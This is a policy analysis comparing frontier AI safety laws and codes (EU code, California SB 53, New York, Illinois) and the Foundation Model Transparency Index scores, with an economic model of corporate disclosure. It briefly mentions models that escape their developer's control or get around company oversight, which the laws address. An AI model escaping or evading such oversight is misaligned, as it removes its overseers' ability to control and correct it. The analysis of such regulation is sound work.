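The company chooses success on five of the 20 networks as its trigger. Because a model can improve quickly during training, engineers also run a lighter automated test each time they double the computing power used. The EU code calls the moments when a company runs these lighter tests "trigger points" and the levels of danger "systemic risk tiers".

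When a model crosses the trigger, the company adds a filter that blocks requests about attacking industrial equipment, checks the identity of customers who do security work, and stores the model's weights so that no single employee can copy them. The weights need protection because the filter and the identity checks only work on the company's own service.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model. The model succeeds on six networks, so the company hires outside hackers to attack the filter for two weeks. If they can't get past it, the executive responsible for risk approves the release. If they can, the company improves the filter and repeats the test, or offers the model only to a few vetted customers.

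The company chose every number in this example. With a trigger of 15 networks instead of five, it could have released the same model without any of the extra safeguards. Either trigger would satisfy SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds but doesn't set their level. The EU code requires more reasoning from a signatory, which must justify its criteria for accepting a risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates, but the company must state its assumptions.

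A developer that operates in both places can write one document for both. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, released an example framework in August 2025 and put it in the public domain. It covers risk identification, evaluation standards, monitoring and the allocation of responsibility. By November, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also drew on SB 53.

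### What the EU code gives the regulator

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act's first test is the amount of computation used to train a model. CSIS puts the threshold for basic duties at 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual arithmetic steps. The heavier duties start at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher, but the AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

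The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about such a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office then gets access to the unredacted text within five business days. Every later update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

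Signatories also have to reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a weakened safeguard gives them reason to doubt it. The reassessment must cover any times the company didn't follow the framework, and why. A regulator would probably find this record of lapses more useful than the framework. But the code's rule on framework notifications covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the reassessment.

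BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the signatory's report on each model is also due before the model goes on the market. In the water example, the AI Office would therefore read about the six successes before release. Signatories publish summaries only "as necessary", according to LexBlog, so a resident who drinks the water might never hear of the successes.

The code is also unusual in requiring a company to say who is responsible for a risk. It separates four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The wording has proved hard to apply. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still clarifying how companies should interpret it, and included a detailed checklist.

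About 26 companies had signed the EU's AI code by August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's refusal to sign matters more than the drop in signatories, because many of the small signatories don't build models that the safety chapter covers. Meta said the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

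Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear. Even for signatories, the code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The advantage of signing is mostly practical, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

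### What California makes public

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report by the day of release, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

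The law is concerned with catastrophes, which it defines narrowly as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

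The danger to the water utilities fits the law's definition if the criminals tell the model to attack and leave it to work alone, but arguably not if they direct each step themselves, even if the same towns lose their water. A developer could lawfully leave the second case out of its Californian framework.

The rule on incidents has a similar gap, because theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. In Europe, a signatory of the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

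Large developers assess their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and give the state confidential summaries of these assessments. A developer often uses a model internally for months before selling it and publishes the transparency report only at release, so these summaries may be the only early notice anyone outside the company receives.

When a large developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. The law does require companies to disclose such changes, but it still lets them weaken their commitments. The company with the water test could raise its trigger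 from five networks to 15, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would break the law only if it missed the deadline or misled the public, and it has some room to argue about which changes are material because the law doesn't define the word.

| What the company hands over | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office: unredacted, within five business days. Public: a summary, where necessary | Public: full document, with permitted redactions |
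| Documents about a model | AI Office: risk report before release. Customers: technical documentation | Public: transparency report by the day of release |
| Incident reports | AI Office: two to 15 days, depending on the harm | State: 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent |
| Risks from internal use | AI Office: the framework must take account of models the company uses | State: confidential summary, normally every three months |
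| Changes to the framework | AI Office: updated text with a changelog for every change | Public: justification within 30 days of a material change |

European rules therefore give regulators more information than California's do, but California's give the public more. A journalist in Brussels who wants to know how a signatory handles cyberattacks may learn most from what the company published to comply with California law.

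California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue of more than $500 million. The more important change is probably that a large developer can now be liable for failing to comply with its own framework, whereas before 2026 a company that ignored its voluntary policy mainly risked embarrassment.

### Tighter versions in New York and Illinois

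The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text keeps California's thresholds and ten framework topics, with small changes in wording. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A New York official could use that wording to reject a vague framework that California might accept.

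New York also assigns oversight to a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office through fees and must file a statement every two years that names their contacts and, if they are privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California.

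Illinois adopted the 72-hour limit and the higher New York penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state also added a requirement that the summaries in large developers' transparency reports be machine-readable. This should make it easier to compare developers or notice when one stops reporting a result. The state's largest addition, an annual outside audit, doesn't start until 2028.

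| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Training threshold for main duties | 10²⁵ FLOPs, or designation | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
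| Usual incident deadline | Two to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The voluntary counterpart

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through their Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework to go with it. Participating organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, manage incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

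There is no computing threshold, so small developers and companies that only build on other firms' models can take part. Companies are not fined if they don't. About 20 organisations, including several frontier developers, reported in the first round. The public can read the answers without asking a regulator, and because companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than their separately designed frameworks.

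But companies answer the questionnaire in their own words. The developer in the water example could write a page about its cybersecurity testing without mentioning the 20 networks or the trigger of five. It could even do so without having a threshold, because the questionnaire collects information about practices and doesn't require a company to adopt them. The questionnaire covers more kinds of organisation than SB 53 does, but it is less certain to produce answers that a reader could check.

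### Nine frameworks side by side

CSIS compared nine texts, following developments up to June 2026. Six were state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislation.

CSIS reads all nine as expecting a developer to write a safety framework, assess its model's risks, reduce them and publish the framework in some form. That form varies widely, from California's full document to the EU's occasional summary. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights, and CSIS finds it surprising that Anthropic's omits them. Only the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act lack whistleblower protections.

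CSIS explains that many of the same people and companies worked on several of the nine texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the Californian expert report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on almost all of the texts. Because the texts share authors and lobbyists, their agreement is weaker evidence of a sound approach than it would be if governments had reached it separately, though it does show what the industry was willing to accept.

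The texts agree much less on which models and harms they cover. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and around 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those numbers, the EU's heavier duties would apply to about six times as many models as California's. The estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. CSIS concludes from the estimates that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, yet Anthropic, which has no model above 10²⁶ in those estimates, published a framework to comply with it.

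The American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by poorly supervised models, and most also cover loss of control. The EU code adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It also defines a serious incident more broadly. A single death can count, while the American threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

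State bills also tended to lose their strictest provisions before becoming law. The full shutdown requirement was dropped when SB 1047 failed. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed too high a risk, but lawmakers removed the ban. None of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

CSIS uses Anthropic's Mythos model to show why this matters. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited group of vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws in software, which was consistent with the company's promise in Seoul. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that a competitor might have released the same model for commercial reasons. The case is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can work at least once, but Anthropic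 had more interest than most companies in being seen to keep its word.

### Who checks the framework

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California lawmakers added a requirement for outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Both states now require large developers only to describe how they use third parties and to disclose how far those parties were involved in assessing a model, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

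The EU code requires outside evaluators unless a similarly safe model exists or the company can't find qualified experts. Industry groups complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act. According to CSIS, Bengio replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

Illinois kept the requirement as an annual audit, and compromise probably helped it survive. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic and Senate Republicans. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

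Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

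Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. It is a real step in that direction, although the auditor verifies only that the company complied with its own framework. In the water example, the auditor could confirm that the company ran its test, recorded six successes and added the safeguards it had promised. A company that set its trigger at 15 and followed its framework perfectly could receive an equally good report. ISO/IEC 42001 audits have the same weakness.

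Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires. CSIS also worries that duties and possible penalties for evaluators could discourage the small groups of independent researchers who now do much of this work.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal law that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft contains the same core duties as the state laws and includes a role for independent verification organisations. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed provided for a milder form of federal override. It allowed a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule instead of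 the state's, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic now has two documents about severe risks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, addresses SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary policy. Anthropic describes it as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI also has a compliance document alongside its Preparedness Framework.

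Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a civil action, so its lawyers will want to include only promises that it is certain to keep. A voluntary policy can be more ambitious, with plans for research that may fail or safeguards for models that don't exist yet. If a company had to use a single document for both purposes, it might well drop the ambitious parts.

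The arrangement also makes the company's commitments harder to track. A reader who finds a strict threshold in the voluntary policy has to check whether it also appears in the legal one. If it doesn't, the company may be able to drop the threshold without publishing a justification. Developers have previously revised voluntary policies without announcing the changes. SB 53 made some commitments firmer, but it may also have given companies a reason to leave their most demanding ones out of the legal policy.

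A court might not respect this division. SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a voluntary policy could qualify whatever its title. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to any statement a frontier developer makes, including those in a voluntary policy.

### Redaction and who can see the full version

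Developers have good reasons to keep parts of these documents secret. If the water company published how the outside hackers had got past an early version of its filter, it would give instructions to the next attackers. A precise account of how it stores its weights would help a thief. All three state laws therefore allow redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They also allow redactions for trade secrets, a commercial reason that gives companies much more latitude to withhold information.

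The security argument for removing details is stronger for some details than for others. Criminals would gain little from learning that the company's trigger is five networks out of 20, but readers need that number to judge whether the framework is strict. Readers also need to know who makes the final decision, and that would be of little use to criminals too. A company that removes such details on security grounds should have to explain what an attacker could do with them. The law requires companies to justify redactions only as far as they can without revealing the secret.

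The usual argument is that security justifies withholding information from the public, while regulators and auditors can still see the full version. The EU code works this way, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Illinois gives the auditor full access, though the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, without copying it or taking notes. But state officials receive the redacted audit report. Smith Moses reproduces bill language that would let the regulator or the attorney general inspect an unredacted version on request.

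California has the weakest arrangement. Under SB 53, the developer keeps the unredacted text and has no routine duty to send it to anyone, so nobody outside the company has to read it before an accident. The text would be useful to investigators afterward, if they could obtain it.

Sending full versions to more people increases the risk of theft, because each copy is another target and a state agency may protect its copy less well than the developer would. The Illinois rules on reading documents at the company's premises are a sensible way to reduce this risk, and a regulator could also read them there instead of holding a copy. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the Illinois bill, as saying that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That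 is a fair description for the auditor, but everyone else will have to trust the auditor and will need to know enough about the audit to decide whether they should.

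## Transparency scores: how much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to score how much AI developers disclose. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has published it three times since October 2023. The team awards each company up to 100 points for information about its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, while transparency laws and standards were spreading. About two-thirds of the fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored, so it is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it first appears.

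### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, in three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the usage policy forbids and how the company reports incidents.

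The researchers contacted 23 developers in April 2025. Seven agreed to fill in a report on all 100 indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports from public documents for six others they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent searched the same documents and found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned irrelevant material, which the researchers had to remove. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part and have no score.

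Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies saw their draft scores and could send corrections or new information. These responses raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. A final score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into responding.

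The team has some ties to what it measures. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, helped write the EU's code of practice. Wan and colleagues disclose both ties and say that the industry partnerships didn't affect the scores. Readers can partly check this claim because the team publishes each company's answers with a reason for every point it gave or withheld.

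### How a company earns or loses a point

One indicator covers the computing power used in a model's final training run. To earn the point, a developer must give the number of operations to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured them. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists IBM's figure as 5.66 × 10²³ operations. IBM calculated this by multiplying 832,102 hours of processor time by a measured speed of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour, and earned the point.

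Meta didn't earn the point for disclosing how many operations its training took. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company said that training had taken 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, but a reader can't convert hours into operations without knowing how fast the chips worked in practice. The same figure also earned no points for training time, hardware or energy use. The energy decision looks harsh, because Meta gave a power consumption of 700 watts per processor, and multiplying the two numbers gives roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours. The researchers withheld the point because Meta had reported power instead of energy.

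Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it, but none for stating that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering", which could describe almost any method. OpenAI disclosed nothing about its training compute.

A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information. IBM didn't disclose what it pays one data supplier, but the researchers gave it the point because it said its contract prevented disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic calls the same information proprietary and receives no point, because it didn't claim that a contract prevented disclosure. IBM also earned five points because it doesn't train on customers' prompts and acquired no new human-generated data for the model, so it had no data workers' pay or instructions to describe.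 The public learns something from these answers, but the rule makes it easier for a company with a simpler way of building models to score high.

The researchers score what a company discloses without testing whether it is true. IBM's compute figure could come from a faulty measurement and still earn the point. The figure is also for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model.

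IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certification process also helped it earn a transparency point, a rare direct link between a management-system standard and a transparency score. One indicator requires a developer to name an outside party with access to its training data, and IBM's report named Schellman, the firm that audited the company for the standard. Readers don't learn what Schellman thought of the data.

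### What the companies scored

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company | Signed |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers | Signed |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company | Signed |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company | Signed |
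| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company | Signed |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers | Not signed |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company | Not signed |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers | Not signed |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers | Signed |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers | Not signed |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers | Safety chapter only |

Scores varied widely around the mean of 41. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition, while seven of the other 12 companies scored 35 or less. IBM has advertised the result, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* points out that the company finished 23 points ahead of its nearest rival.

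Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average, they earned 15% of the points for its size, languages, subject matter and accessibility. They earned 25% for disclosing how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' wider impact. They earned 69% each for usage policies and release documents. All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Companies have a reason to publish terms of use even without being scored, because the terms help them defend themselves in court.

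Companies disclosed far more about what their models could do than about their risks and safeguards. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

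Security disclosures were better than earlier research had suggested. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures, and they think a company can provide this level of detail with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google provided it, although both had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

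The total score is a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety, because publishing the terms of use counts as much as publishing a risk evaluation. OpenAI scored seven out of ten on the indicators covering a model's risks and built-in safeguards, and Writer scored four, yet Writer's total is more than twice OpenAI's. Those ten indicators are a better starting point for a reader who cares mainly about dangerous capabilities.

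IBM's model is also much smaller than those that worry regulators most. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, used 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose almost everything on the list, but doing so might do more harm to the business of a company with a far more expensive and dangerous model.

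### How much did transparency decline?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary, warns that the scoring criteria changed between 2024 and 2025, but still uses the fall in the average score as its main evidence of decline. Others have repeated that figure more often than the warning. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, repeats the "notable decline" and suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. The scores can't confirm that explanation because they don't measure how quickly companies released models.

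The 2024 and 2025 averages cover different sets of companies. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The five companies scored only in 2024 had averaged around 63, while the four added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Replacing those five companies with these four would have lowered the overall average even if no company had changed its behaviour.

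Seven of the nine developers scored lower and two scored higher, with a median change of minus six points. A few large changes strongly affected the average. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. Without Mistral and Meta, the average score rose by about one and a half points.

The indicators also changed, so even a six-point fall doesn't measure a change in disclosure alone. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 36 were modified versions of earlier ones, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a clear but incomplete description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest data sources, and they could earn some points by explaining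 that another firm, such as a cloud provider, held the missing information.

Scores also varied with who prepared the report. Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. A company can disclose new information in its own report, but researchers can only use what is already public. Less open companies are probably also less likely to volunteer a report. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. Its flagship had also changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. Neither reason applies to Meta, which wrote its own report in both years and kept releasing its model weights.

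The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 and declined to answer the same question a year later. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing on size |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing on its supplier |
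| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors | Type of processor, but not the number |
| Amazon | How it labels new versions and notifies customers | No versioning protocol for its Nova models |

Stricter criteria can't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its data size. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that the data-size question already required a figure in suitable units, to one significant figure, and the 2025 wording is almost the same. AI21 Labs had previously met that requirement. Meta went further and released no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Meta's 2024 report had described which behaviours the company prohibited in Llama 2, but it published nothing similar for Llama 4.

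These cases show that some companies withdrew information, but not how much transparency declined across the industry. The team could measure that decline by rescoring the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators. Without that measurement, it is fair to conclude that most of the companies scored in both years became somewhat less transparent, and that Meta became much less so.

The six companies in all three editions of the index averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies write their own reports, so it isn't clear how much more open they are now than in 2023. Companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

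### Other scores published in 2026

The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's website. The paper also appeared in a journal in 2026, so citations of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the same scores, not a new edition.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a separate assessment, suggests that companies remain far apart in how they share information. Of the nine companies it graded, one got a B+, two got a B−, and six got between D+ and D−. The institute used its own ten indicators, so the grades can't show whether the companies improved after 2025.

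Another gap in the transparency index is that it scores each developer on one flagship model, while many customers now use agents built on those models. Two agents can run on the same model and pose different risks if one can only read a calendar and the other can send payments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) therefore documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents. A developer could do well on the transparency index by testing its model thoroughly while telling customers little about the agent they are using.

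### Do companies that follow standards disclose more?

The eight companies that had signed at least part of the EU code averaged 45.0 on the transparency index, and the five that hadn't averaged 33.8. The 11.2-point gap depends heavily on individual companies. It shrinks to about four points without IBM, which signed, and grows to about 19 without AI21 Labs, which didn't.

The gap is more consistent on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards. Signatories averaged 4.5 points on these indicators and non-signatories 1.8. Without IBM, signatories still averaged 3.9. These indicators are also closer to what the code's safety chapter covers, but that doesn't establish that the code caused the gap.

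The dates make it unlikely that the code affected the scores. Companies chose their flagship models in May 2025 and the first reports were ready by the end of June, but the code came out in July. Companies could still add information in August and September, but Wan and colleagues believe the code did not influence the level of transparency they measured. More plausibly, companies that already published risk evaluations found the code easier to sign. Most documents produced under the code also go to a regulator, and the index gives no credit for information that only a regulator can see.

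There is some evidence that the code affected what companies wrote about. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks listed in the code, to its safety framework. Google had already published the framework, so the addition wouldn't necessarily raise its transparency score.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone seems to be no better a guide to how much a company discloses publicly. Five of the six certificate holders that CEPA names have a transparency score. Some may have been certified after the scoring, but the scores range widely, from OpenAI's 35 to IBM's 95.

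Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have more similar totals. The five that were scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

Companies with similar totals can also disclose different things. On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven points each, while Meta earned one. Across the whole index, the most similar pairs of companies are Alibaba with DeepSeek and Midjourney with xAI. Each pair got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, and none of the four companies belongs to the Forum. Companies can evidently make similar disclosures without a shared membership, for instance because they face the same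 customers and lawsuits or because they disclose very little.

A better test of the code would follow the same companies on the same indicators before and after it took effect. Suppose signatories rose from 45 to 55 over that period and non-signatories rose from 34 to 41. Signatories gained ten points and non-signatories seven, but researchers could attribute the three-point difference to the code only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They could check that by looking at indicators the code doesn't address, such as the water used in training. If signatories also gained more on those, something other than the code was probably responsible.

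With only five non-signatories, one unusual company could still determine the result. Scoring more developers and keeping the indicators fixed for several years would help.

### Why companies stay silent

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies should disclose almost everything even if no law or standard requires it. If buyers treat silence as bad news and companies can't lie, a company that is better than buyers would guess has a reason to prove it. Once the best companies have done so, buyers think less of those that stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too.

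In a simple example, five firms sell products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. Buyers know these five values but not which firm's product has which value. If every firm stays silent, buyers will pay the average, 60, so the firms with products worth 80 and 100 gain by disclosing. Buyers then offer the remaining three firms an average of 40, and the firm with the product worth 60 discloses. The average for the last two is 30, so the firm with the product worth 40 discloses too. The last firm has nothing to gain by disclosing, but buyers can work out that its product is worth 20.

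The result changes if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs each firm 25, and buyers expect only the two lowest firms to stay silent. Buyers will then pay 30 for a silent firm's product.

| Value of the firm's product | Income from disclosing, after the cost of 25 | Income from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 30 | Silence |
| 40 | 15 | 30 | Silence |
| 60 | 35 | 30 | Disclose |
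| 80 | 55 | 30 | Disclose |
| 100 | 75 | 30 | Disclose |

No firm wants to change its choice and the buyers' expectation is correct, so this is an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. If buyers expect the three lowest firms to stay silent, they will pay 40 for a silent firm's product. The firm worth 60 then earns 40 by staying silent and 35 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The same firms with the same costs can therefore disclose more or less, depending on what buyers expect. When most of an industry withholds something, buyers have little reason to think badly of one more company that does the same.

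A common reporting standard could encourage disclosure by making it cheaper. If the cost in the example fell from 25 to five, only the lowest firm would stay silent. But a template mainly saves staff time, and AI developers complain mostly about other costs. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose companies to claims from harmed customers. Google told the team that details of its computing power could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models.

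Several of the index's results fit the economic argument. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30 and the two consumer companies 22.5. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards and to distrust a supplier that won't answer. Most people choosing a chatbot don't ask about these things. The argument also fits the finding that companies disclose more about capability tests than risk tests, since good capability results attract customers, while bad risk results may lead to lawsuits.

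The assumption that silence is bad news works less well for the leading developers. When OpenAI won't say how much computing power it used, buyers don't seem to conclude that its model is poor, because the company could be protecting a valuable secret. Anthropic gave that explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. If more computing power is good news, the developers that used the most should have been the most willing to disclose it, but those that probably used the most were the most secretive about it.

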